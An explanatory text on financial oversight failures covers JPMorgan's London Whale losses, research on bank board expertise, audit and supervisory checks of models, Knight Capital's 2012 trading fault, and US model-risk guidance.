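In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, had the figures that LTCM's lenders lacked. It had a record of every position in its Synthetic Credit Portfolio and five measures of the portfolio's risk, each with a limit or warning level. The portfolio still lost at least $6.2 billion that year, more than three times the revenue from its first five years combined.

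The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits. Rivals called the head trader, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move prices. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. Iksil and the three colleagues most involved declined to be interviewed, so their side comes mainly from those records and from notes of the bank's own interviews.

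### A hedge that changed direction

The portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, which work much like insurance. The buyer of protection pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a named company defaults on its debts. One contract can cover a group of companies, such as the 125 in a North American index called IG9. Premiums rise when investors worry about defaults. A seller who has agreed to insure a debt for 2 percent a year has a paper gain if the going rate falls to 1.9 percent, because a new seller would get less for the same promise.

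The office began this trading in 2006, and for years it bought more protection than it sold. That made sense as a hedge, since the contracts would gain value in a crisis that hurt the bank's loans. But the bank could not later produce documents showing which assets the portfolio hedged or how its size was chosen. During 2011 the portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion, measured by the net amount of debt it covered.

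In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily and helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that closing the portfolio would cost $590 million. Instead, they sold protection, mostly on financially stronger companies, while continuing to buy it on weaker ones. The premiums would help pay for the protection they bought, and the opposite positions were supposed to offset each other. By the end of March the portfolio had reached $157 billion.

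An invented example shows how this can lower measured risk and increase the possible loss. Ignoring defaults and interest,

change in value ≈ debt covered × change in annual premium × years left

Suppose a portfolio has bought five years of protection on $10 billion of risky debt. It now sells five years of protection on $40 billion of safer debt, for which the premium usually moves a quarter as much.

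| Change in the two premiums | Protection bought on risky debt | Protection sold on safer debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky falls 0.4 points, safer falls 0.1 | −$200 million | +$200 million | $0 |
| Risky falls 0.4 points, safer falls 0.05 | −$200 million | +$100 million | −$100 million |
| Risky falls 0.4 points, safer rises 0.05 | −$200 million | −$100 million | −$300 million |

Without the second position, the portfolio would lose $200 million in every row. A model that assumes the usual relationship predicts the result in the first row, so it shows almost no risk. In the third row, adding the second position makes the loss larger. The seller must also pay if the safer companies default.

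Early 2012 resembled the second row. Premiums fell quickly on weaker companies and more slowly on stronger ones, and the traders responded by selling still more protection. One internal analysis put their IG9 position at $82 billion, over half the market in that index. Sales on that scale probably held premiums down and made the earlier sales look profitable, but only while the selling continued. By late March the office had sold more protection than it had bought, so a credit crisis would have hurt the portfolio as well as the bank's loans.

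### The plan that managers could not explain

Iksil presented the strategy to the office's senior London managers on 26 January. One of his proposals was to "sell the forward spread and buy protection on the tightening move". Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office from New York, later told the Subcommittee that she could not say exactly what the presentation meant. Her chief risk officer said it did not contain enough information to be clear. The officer in charge of market risk thought Iksil meant buying low and selling high.

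It is unclear whether Drew saw the presentation at the time, and investigators found no formal approval. The London managers apparently agreed to it, since the trading began at once. The presentation warned that a portfolio already down $100 million could lose another $500 million, which the managers could understand without following the jargon. Four days later Iksil wrote to his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, that the size of the positions was becoming "scary". He thought the only option was to stop adding to them and let them expire. Investigators found no written reply, and Iksil went on trading.

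### Five measures and more than 330 breaches

The portfolio went over all five of the office's limits in the first quarter:

| Measure | What it tracks | What happened in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss a model expects the portfolio to stay within on most days | Over the limit for four days in January, for both the office and the whole bank |
| CS01 | The effect of a rise of 0.01 percentage points in premiums | Twice the limit in January, more than 11 times the limit by mid-April |
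| CSW10% | The effect of premiums rising by a tenth | Repeatedly over the limit in March |
| Stress loss | The loss in an imagined market crisis | Over the limit in March |
| Stop-loss advisory | The actual loss over a set period | Past the warning level in March |

Between January and April, the office breached its limits and advisories more than 330 times. Traders, risk staff and managers received routine reports of the breaches, and Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, was notified of one in January. Managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The office had no limit on how much of any one market it could hold, although JPMorgan's investment bank commonly set such limits for the same contracts.

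In February a separate measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. Staff in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The actual loss was close to it, partly by luck, because the traders made some of their largest purchases after it was calculated. Even a manager who doubted the figure could have asked what would have to happen for the portfolio to lose that much.

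The limits did have some effect. Iksil complained that two of them had kept him from selling as much protection as he wanted. On 22 March the portfolio breached CSW10%, which Drew considered the most important limit, and the next day she ordered the traders to "put phones down". Martin-Artajo had told her they were trading to "defend" their positions. Drew thought people should buy or sell something for its value, so she could recognise this as a bad reason to trade without understanding the trades.

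### A new model cuts the risk figure in half

The January VaR breach ended because the office changed its model. The office's analysts argued that the old model was too conservative, and the bank approved a replacement while the portfolio was still over the limit. The new model immediately halved the portfolio's VaR. The bank did not lower the limit to match, so the traders could take roughly twice as much risk before reaching it.

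The change also misled outsiders. On 13 April the bank reported that the office's VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, only $3 million more than in the previous quarter, and did not mention the new model. The old model would have given $129 million. An investor comparing the two published figures would have concluded that little had changed in a quarter when the portfolio tripled. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes concerns about the disclosure and about whether VaR models capture the risks at all.

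In May the bank went back to the old model after finding that staff were entering data into the new one by hand and that the calculations contained errors. JPMorgan's internal task force traced one error to a spreadsheet that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This made rates look about half as volatile as they were. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, for example, the change is 9.5 percent of the average but only 4.8 percent of the sum.

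Finding that formula required opening the spreadsheet, but anyone who saw the two VaR figures could have asked why the reported risk had halved overnight when the positions had not. The bank could also have refused to let a unit that was over its limit switch to a more lenient model. US bank supervisors already expected "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical review by people with the independence, competence and influence to change them.

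Drew did not take a huge loss as evidence against the figures either. When the portfolio lost more than $400 million on 10 April, she told Dimon it was "an 8 standard deviation event". If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss that extreme would occur about once in six trillion years of trading, so the estimate of normal daily gains and losses was much more likely to be wrong. In the same message, Drew also gave a better explanation, saying that other traders expected the bank to sell and were moving prices against it.

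### Losses of $719 million or $1.2 billion

The traders also decided each day what their positions were worth. For each contract, dealers quote a price at which they would buy and a higher price at which they would sell. Accounting rules require the price in that range that best represents fair value, and allow the midpoint as a practical choice. In early January the office generally used prices near the midpoint, but by March it was choosing prices that made its losses look smaller.

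For example, the range for one IG9 contract at the end of March was 1.1075 to 1.1375 percent a year. The office had sold protection, so a lower premium made its position worth more. It valued the position at 1.1075 percent, although it had traded at 1.13 percent on the last business day of the month. On 10 April it raised the premium it used to value the same contract by 0.0225 percentage points, the same as the gap between those two figures. This added $88 million to that day's reported loss.

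Julien Grout, the junior trader who entered the prices, kept a spreadsheet for five days of the difference between the reported losses and the losses at midpoint prices. By 16 March the office had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, but at midpoint prices the loss was $593 million. Iksil told Grout that the gap was "getting idiotic".

A small valuation control group in the office checked the traders' prices at the end of each month. It let prices differ from the midpoint by set amounts, and on 30 March the bank's internal auditors criticised it for applying these tolerances without enough evidence. According to the SEC, senior managers learned from reviews begun in late April that the group was woefully ineffective and too dependent on the traders.

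The bank's Controller, its head of accounting, then led a special review of the prices. Her staff compared the office's prices for 18 positions with the dealers' ranges. In January most were close to the midpoint. By the end of March at least 15 were at the edge that favoured the office, and one was outside the range. The Subcommittee found that the office had traded eight of these contracts at the end of March, each time at a less favourable price than the one in its books.

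On 10 May the Controller nevertheless concluded that the office's valuations were "consistent with industry practices" and that it could properly report a first-quarter loss of $719 million. The outside auditor agreed. Midpoint prices would have put the loss at about $1.2 billion. The reviewers had reason to accept most of the prices individually, since each was inside its range, but honest estimates were unlikely to drift so consistently in the traders' favour. The bank changed its mind in June, after investigators heard recordings of the traders disparaging their own prices, and in July it added $660 million to the first-quarter loss.

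### What managers and examiners believed

Drew's team met Dimon on 29 February and discussed reducing risk-weighted assets, but did not mention that the portfolio was growing or had lost money for two months. On 20 March Drew gave a presentation to the directors' risk committee, which was not told about the losses or the breached limits. That day the traders' daily report, which Drew said she never read, described a "lag" of $600 million to $800 million in the portfolio's results. At a long meeting on 21 March she received position figures that were two weeks old. The next day she discovered how much the positions had grown, and a colleague wrote that she was "freaking".

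John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, said he did not know the portfolio's size or nature until newspapers reported on it on 6 April. A week later Dimon dismissed the reports as a "tempest in a teapot". By then he had information about three months of losses and how hard it would be to exit the positions. According to the magazine *CFO*, the bank's task force thought Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told". In *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013), the journalist Stephen Gandel questions how independent this judgment was, because the task force said its views of Dimon were consistent with Dimon's own conclusions.

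Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, had less information. The bank had not told them that the portfolio grew more than tenfold in 2011, and in late January 2012 it said it planned to shrink the portfolio. In February and March the bank left important data out of its regular reports, and the examiners did not notice. They had timely reports of the limit breaches and advance notice of a new model expected to cut VaR by 44 percent, but the Subcommittee found no evidence that they asked about either.

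The examiners were surprised to read about the trades in the press. They questioned the bank, accepted its reassurances, and by the end of April considered the matter closed. They learned how bad things were in May, a few days before the bank announced a $2 billion loss.

### Two prices for the same contract

The traders' counterparties had a simpler way to check the valuations. The two sides of a credit derivative post collateral as its value changes, so they have to agree on a price. From March onward, counterparties objected that the office was pricing trades too much in its own favour. The amount in dispute peaked at $690 million in mid-April. Drew said the office had never before had a dispute of more than $200 million.

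Morgan Stanley, which had the largest dispute, noticed that JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same contracts at prices close to Morgan Stanley's, while the office's prices were far off. The investment bank took its midpoint prices from an independent service. Under the document that authorised the office's credit trading in 2006, the office was supposed to use the investment bank's prices.

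On 23 March the London managers had accused the investment bank of using the wrong prices. Daniel Pinto, one of its executives, pointed out that the investment bank had no large collateral disputes, which it would have had if its prices were wrong. The same test would have shown that the office's own prices were wrong. Dimon later told the traders to try a similar test, using prices closer to the midpoint to see whether the disputes shrank. In May the bank's deputy chief risk officer ordered the office to use the independent service, and by the end of the month the disputes had almost disappeared.

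Even then, Hogan told examiners that nobody had mispriced the portfolio. One examiner wondered how the bank could settle a dispute by accepting the other side's price without admitting that its own had been wrong.

Overseers could compare the two sets of prices without judging whether the strategy was sound. The comparison could show that the office was hiding a loss of several hundred million dollars, but not that the positions might go on to lose billions. But it might have helped a great deal in mid-March, when the hidden loss was already $432 million and the traders were adding $40 billion of new positions. By the time the disputes peaked, Drew had stopped the trading and the bank held positions it could not easily sell.

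### Misunderstanding, deception or ignored alarms?

Deception explains some of the failure. The false prices hid much of the loss in March, and examiners and directors lacked important facts. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $920 Million for London Whale Loss* quotes the Federal Reserve's finding that the bank lacked adequate controls to ensure that relevant information reached senior managers and the board. But the regular reports showed the limit breaches, so the managers who received them could tell that the portfolio was far over its limits without relying on the traders' honesty.

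A lack of understanding may help explain why they did so little. The traders and analysts answered each alarm, for example by saying that a model was too conservative or that a result was not "sensible". A manager who did not know how the portfolio could lose money was poorly placed to judge these answers, which came from people who wanted to keep trading. But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because Credit Suisse's staff explained away Archegos's breaches in much the same way nine years later, when the strategy was much simpler.

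JPMorgan was the world's largest derivatives dealer, and its investment bank supplied the specialists who dismantled the portfolio after April, but nobody had asked them to review the January plan. In its summary of early findings, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank said that the office's judgment was poor and that scrutiny did not keep up with the portfolio. Dimon told the Senate that the traders lacked "the requisite understanding" of their new risks. If so, an outside specialist would have had to do more than confirm that the traders could explain their plan.

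Managers could have made up for some of their ignorance with a rule that a breach stops new trades until someone outside the office has explained the breach. Such a rule would sometimes stop trading over a false alarm, and the old VaR model may really have overstated the risk. If the bank had applied the rule in January and then closed the portfolio, it would have lost about $590 million by the traders' own estimate, less than a tenth of what it eventually lost.

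## Trained directors and auditors: the measured difference

JPMorgan's specialists dismantled the London portfolio after April 2012, but nobody can know whether they would have rejected the plan in January. Official inquiries also seldom cover banks that avoided disaster. Researchers have therefore compared large numbers of banks to see whether those with more expert overseers did better. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 was a good opportunity for this because it hit hundreds of banks at once.

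### Ratings in place of analysis

Many banks lost money on securities built from pools of home loans. A typical deal divided the pool's payments into layers, and investors in the safest layer lost money only after defaults had wiped out the layers below it.

Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and the safest layer loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, this happens in fewer than one deal in 1,000. Now suppose house prices have a 10 percent chance of falling everywhere, in which case 40 percent of borrowers default, and otherwise just under 7 percent do. Each mortgage still has a 10 percent chance of default, but the safest layer now loses money in about one deal in ten.

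A buyer could have examined every loan and still missed this danger, because it came from what the loans had in common. Many banks left the judgment to credit rating agencies, firms that grade securities by how likely they are to pay in full. The agencies were supposed to be the second expert, but they gave securities backed by risky mortgages ratings that were far too high, as *Enlisting Internal and External Financial Gatekeepers* (2018) notes. The fact that many banks bought the securities was little reassurance, because so many of them relied on the same few agencies. In 2013 the European Union passed laws intended to reduce this reliance on ratings.

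A director who understood these securities might have questioned the ratings. Two well-known studies tested whether banks with such directors did better, and their results seem to conflict.

### German boards with less finance experience lost more

In Germany, a supervisory board appoints and monitors the managers who run a bank. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, looked up the careers of 593 board members at the country's 29 largest banks. They scored each person on 14 yes-or-no questions. Three were about education, such as whether the person had a degree in business or economics, six about finance experience, such as having worked in a bank or traded in financial markets, and five about management. They compared each bank's average score with its losses from January 2007 to September 2008, which they could establish for 25 banks.

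Only finance experience had a statistically significant link to losses. Hau and Thum calculated that a bank whose board scored one standard deviation higher on it lost 46 percent less, relative to its assets. They took that figure directly from a regression on a logarithmic scale, and converting it gives a smaller reduction:

1 − e^(−1.083 × 0.428) = 37 percent

That is still a large difference, although finance experience explained only about 15 percent of the variation in losses between banks.

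It is unclear whether the boards caused the difference. Thirteen of the 29 banks belonged mainly to the state, and after allowing for size, their losses were about three times those of private banks. Their boards also had many politicians and civil servants. Among the members who represented the owners, 10 percent at state banks had worked in financial markets, compared with 37 percent at private banks. The state banks may have lost more because of their boards or because of some other aspect of state ownership.

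To test whether board competence affected losses, Hau and Thum used only the differences in competence that came from state ownership and political appointments. A reckless chief executive might choose directors who won't ask questions, but cannot choose whether the state owns the bank. Competence was still linked to losses, and this method rules out the reckless executive as the explanation. However, it works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board's competence, which is hard to accept because industry observers thought the state banks had no viable business of their own and bought risky securities to make up for it.

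Hau and Thum reply that a poor business may itself result from a poor board, since incompetent directors are likely to appoint incompetent managers. From 1998 to 2006, private banks earned an average of about €200,000 a year per employee and state banks about €40,000, though the figures varied so much that this gap was not statistically significant. Banks whose boards had more finance experience did have significantly higher profits per employee. If expertise helped only because experienced directors chose better managers, those directors did not necessarily understand the mortgage securities their managers bought.

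### American boards with more experts took more risk

In *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) studied independent directors at US banks, meaning those outside the bank's management. Banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it.

Their 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, gives more detail on the sample, which covers 193 to 322 financial firms a year from 2003 to 2008, each with assets of more than $1 billion. Minton and colleagues counted directors as experts if they worked in a financial institution, held a finance job at another kind of company, taught finance, accounting or a similar subject, or invested professionally. By this fairly generous definition, 22 percent of independent directors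 were experts in 2003 and 27 percent in 2008. Two of JPMorgan's 12 independent directors were experts when the crisis began.

| | Hau and Thum | Minton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | The 29 largest in Germany, with losses for 25 | US financial firms with assets above $1 billion |
| Expertise | Board members' experience in banking and financial markets | Share of independent directors with a finance background |
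| Outcome | Losses and write-downs relative to assets | Returns to shareholders |
| Effect of one standard deviation more expertise | Losses about 37 percent lower | A further 5 percent drop in returns, against an average drop of 40 percent |

The American result is less robust than it looks in the table. When Minton and colleagues allowed for differences in lending and funding, such as each bank's lending against real estate, the link between expertise and returns disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger half of the banks. Those with more experts had also kept less capital to absorb losses. But banks with more experts were no more likely than others to receive money from the government's bailout fund, so lower shareholder returns did not necessarily mean a bank came closer to failing.

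### Understanding a risk and wanting less of it

The two findings can both be true because a director who understands a risk may want the bank to take it. Suppose a bank's shareholders have put in $5 and its depositors $95, and the government guarantees the deposits. Ignoring interest, the bank can choose between two investments:

| Investment | Bank's assets afterwards | Left for shareholders | Paid by the government |
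|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $102 | $7 | $0 |
| Risky, good outcome (50%) | $112 | $17 | $0 |
| Risky, bad outcome (50%) | $88 | $0 | $7 |
| Risky, average | $100 | $8.50 | $3.50 |

The risky investment is worse overall, leaving the bank with an average of $100 instead of $102, but it is better for the shareholders because someone else pays when it fails. A director who could not work this out might turn the investment down out of caution, while an expert acting for the shareholders would have a reason to approve it.

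Minton and colleagues favour this explanation. In their draft, banks with more experts also had better share returns in 2006, as one would expect if the experts had encouraged risks that paid off until the crisis. They concluded that the results did not arise because powerful chief executives had chosen experts who would approve anything. They could not rule out that banks inclined to take risks were more likely to recruit experts. Hau and Thum acknowledged that shareholders can also gain from excessive risk, but thought this probably mattered less than bad pay schemes and weak monitoring.

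The studies also compared different kinds of people. Many of the less expert directors in Germany were politicians with almost no financial experience, and such a board can hardly restrain a strategy it does not recognise as risky. Adding someone who has traded securities at least makes restraint possible. Whether the board uses that knowledge to restrain managers depends on whom the directors answer to and who pays for a failure. Incentives also mattered at Credit Suisse, where business managers could see how little margin Archegos had posted but did not want to lose the client.

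### What later studies add

Later work has not settled the disagreement, and the difference between Germany and the United States cannot fully explain it. In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015) studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. More financial expertise on the board was associated with more risk and no better performance, much as in the United States. They suspected that overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards were responsible. By contrast, Martins, Mateus and two colleagues compared 72 listed European banks and found that those with more banking experts on their supervisory boards did better in the crisis.

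How directors gained their financial experience may matter. Fernandes and Fich (2023), in *Are outside directors with greater board tenure valuable*, found that US directors who gained it through long service on their own bank's board were more effective than those who gained it elsewhere. Banks with more long-serving independent directors took less risk before the crisis, earned better returns during it and were less likely to need a bailout. Directors who have watched one bank for years may know what its normal results look like, a part of domain understanding that a newly hired expert lacks. Another possible explanation is that directors stay longer at banks that are already well run.

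Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, are more confident that expertise helps. They list studies from Europe, Asia, Africa and the United States, most of which link competent boards to better performance. But they leave out Minton and colleagues and Froneberg and colleagues. Many of the listed studies also measure performance by profit relative to assets or to shareholders' money. Extra risk can raise these measures in ordinary years, as it would for the flood insurer in years without a flood.

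Even if more expertise would help, banks have been slow to acquire it. Since 2009 German law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge to monitor the bank's managers. Hau and colleagues scored the boards of 17 surviving banks again in 2023 and found only a slight improvement. Most of the banks with weak boards in 2008 still had them, and the regulator had rejected very few candidates.

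In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) collected the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. They take no position on whether banking experience is good, but they show that it is rare. At a typical bank, only one of the seven outside directors had ever been a manager in a bank. In 2020, 17 percent of outside directors in the United States had such experience, compared with 24 percent elsewhere. Experienced bankers hold more board seats than other directors, which suggests that banks want them and cannot find enough. Regulators have also pressed harder for independence than for expertise, and the directors who know a bank best are often its former employees.

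### Auditors who check the client's own model

Expertise might be more clearly useful for measurement tasks, because a director who wants a bank to take risks can still want its accounts to be right. *Why Financial Expertise on Audit Committees Matters for Banks* (Daniels School of Management, 2026) gives some support for this. It reports that research by Diana Choi links financial expertise on a bank's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts, to faster and more accurate recognition of loan losses.

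Outside auditors have professional training, but much of what they check has no market price. A company may have to estimate what a business it bought is worth, for example, using a forecast of the cash it will produce:

value = next year's cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return an investor would demand. If the business will produce $10 million next year, growth is 3 percent and the discount rate is 9 percent, the business is worth about $167 million. If growth is 4 percent and the discount rate is 8 percent, it is worth $250 million. An auditor might accept either set of figures as reasonable, yet the second gives a value 50 percent higher.

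Auditing standards let an auditor check a client's estimate by testing the client's model and its inputs, preparing an independent estimate, or looking at what happened afterwards, such as the price in a later sale. Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous interviewed 24 experienced auditors and found that they overwhelmingly tested the client's model. This approach makes each step easy to document, but an auditor who starts from the client's model may never ask whether another model would give a very different answer. JPMorgan's Controller had a similar problem when her staff checked the traders' prices one at a time, found most of them acceptable, and missed the pattern.

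Audit firms employ valuation specialists who could supply the missing knowledge. Griffith later interviewed auditors and specialists and found that auditors tended to make the specialists' work fit the auditors' existing view. When that happens, the audit file shows that a second expert took part, even though that expert may have had little influence on the conclusion.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, inspects a selection of audits each year. In 2024 it found that the four largest US firms had signed off without enough evidence in 20 percent of the audits it reviewed, down from 26 percent in 2023. These figures cover all kinds of shortcomings, including many unrelated to estimates. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

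### Supervisors who approve a bank's risk models

Bank supervisors face a similar problem when they approve the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. Under the standard rules, a loan of €100 to a typical company requires €8 of capital. A bank with an approved model can instead estimate how likely each borrower is to default, and if the model halves the loan's risk weight, the bank needs only €4. The bank gains if its estimates are too low, and the supervisor has to judge a model that the bank's specialists built.

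Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks as they made this change. The banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under approved models with loans still under the standard rules. In an early version of the study, the default rates estimated by the models were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than the others, although the banks held less capital against them.

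A recession can make a model built in good faith look too optimistic. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. The published version, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, adds that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from doing so.

A supervisor who could not follow a bank's model could still check it indirectly by comparing the risk the bank reported with the interest it charged. If the bank reported that two borrowers were equally safe but charged one of them much more, the supervisor could ask why. Some differences would have innocent explanations, such as the length of the loan or competition for the customer.

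### Practitioners who predicted no better than chance

These comparisons use a person's career as a stand-in for good judgment, because outsiders rarely see enough of a director's decisions to score them. Website tests can measure judgment more directly. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and counts how many people in each group buy something. Anyone's prediction about which version would do better can then be checked against the result.

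Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, gave 50 such pairs of pages to 15 people who had each run A/B tests for at least two years. All 50 tests had produced a statistically significant winner. The practitioners skipped any test they recognised and made 740 predictions. They were right 48.5 percent of the time overall and 49.3 percent when they were highly confident, both close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

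They nevertheless agreed with each other far more than chance would explain. As with Goldman's experts who copy each other, each extra person then adds less information:

effective number of people = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.54, the 15 practitioners together supplied about as much independent judgment as 1.8 people. Their majority vote picked the winner in only 24 of the 50 tests. They had answered separately, but had presumably learned the same ideas about what makes a good web page.

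This result has several limitations. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells AI predictions of A/B tests and benefits if human experts look bad, and it describes the finding as exploratory. With only 50 tests, the practitioners' true accuracy could be as high as about 58 percent. The tests were also unusually hard to predict. Companies build a new version of a page because they expect it to win, and in the library that supplied the tests, the new version won about 80 percent of the tests with a significant result. Dooskin chose equal numbers of wins for the old and new versions, so the set included many results that had surprised the people who ran the tests, and knowing that new designs usually win would not have helped a practitioner predict them.

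An earlier survey supports the same conclusion, however. Ron Kohavi, a specialist in online experiments, asked more than 200 practitioners to predict the results of eight real tests and offered a prize to anyone who got six right. They averaged 2.3 correct predictions, and nobody won the prize.

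## Automated trading and bank models: Knight Capital and the rules

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault made its computers buy and sell billions of dollars of shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to question what the computers were doing, whereas directors, auditors and bank supervisors usually have weeks or months to question a strategy. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened that morning. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

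### The eighth server

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. If a customer wanted 10,000 shares, the router might send twenty orders for 500 each. It had to count the shares already bought so that it would stop at 10,000.

An old router function called Power Peg relied on a counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

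In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new program for small investors' orders at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg. To switch on the new code, they reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Over several days, technicians copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth, where the flag still started Power Peg.

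Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. A second technician could have found the mistake by comparing the files on the eight servers, without knowing what the files did.

### Ninety-seven e-mails and a bad repair

From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. To understand them, a reader would have had to remember a function that the firm had retired nine years earlier, but receiving 97 in an hour and a half might have prompted someone to ask what they meant.

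When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not send that information to the router.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. The positions were in an account where Knight temporarily kept trades it could not match to an order, much like the error account Leeson claimed to be running at Barings. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. It also sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to memorize them.

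The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still on those servers, so more customer orders triggered it. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to a fault that appears the same day, and it would have helped if the new code had been the problem.

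By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

### Stopping without understanding

Staff had to understand the router to repair it, but they could have limited the loss by disconnecting it. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do that. Even with guidance, a person might have been slow compared with the router:

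unwanted positions = positions added per second × seconds until trading stops

Knight accumulated $6.65 billion of positions in about 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second, and lost about 7 percent of their value. The table applies those averages to earlier stopping times.

| When trading stops | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
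| After 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| After 2 minutes | $296 million | $20 million |
| After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The positions did not actually grow at a steady pace, and smaller ones would have been cheaper to sell, so the first three losses are probably too high. Still, someone who stopped the trading after two minutes without knowing what was wrong would have saved the firm most of the money it lost.

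Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the trades accumulated, but nothing connected the limit to the router. At the average pace, the positions would have exceeded the limit in less than a second. JPMorgan's managers received reports that they had breached their limits, and they explained the breaches away. An automatic stop acts before anyone has time to argue for an exception, and Knight already used one for some strategies in one trading group.

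A second automatic check could have compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. An overseer does not need to know about software to understand the rule behind this check, which is that the firm should not buy more than its customers asked for.

Automatic stops sometimes halt good trading, which leaves a broker's customers with unfilled orders. They must also measure the right thing. Knight had a cap on prices, but it allowed movements of up to 9.5 percent and did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. A stop that reacts to runaway orders would not have helped at LTCM, which intended all of its trades.

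US rules already required much of this. Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls, but had mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. The staff did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and the firm fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders.

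The rule also required the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with it. Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012, relying on a report in which eight senior employees gave their own certifications. All nine believed that the firm complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

### Effective challenge

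The market access rule covers trading orders, but bank supervisors have also tried to make sure that someone understands the models banks use to set prices, approve loans and measure risk. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", the critical review that supervisors expected of models like JPMorgan's.

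People who check a model need incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are better if they did not build the model and their pay does not depend on approving it. They need enough technical skill to analyze the model critically. They also need somebody to act on what they find, which usually requires formal authority and the support of senior managers. Credit Suisse's analyst saw the danger in Archegos but had too little influence to raise its margin. Barings' directors lacked competence, despite having plenty of influence.

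Reviewers examine whether a model's theory suits its purpose, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with what happens. For example, if a bank's daily losses should exceed its VaR figure 5% of the time, they should do so on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If they do so on 30, luck is a very unlikely explanation. A director could count these days without understanding the formula, but the count would not show how large a rare loss might be.

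Judging the theory takes expertise, and a board that cannot assess a model may be no better at assessing the people who challenge it. It has to rely on their credentials, as Goldman's novice does. Guidance also does not guarantee that anyone will challenge a model. Nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan approved the VaR model that halved its reported risk.

### What changed in April 2026

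The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, after fifteen years. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same guidance. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and describes the challengers in terms similar to SR 11-7's. They need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made.

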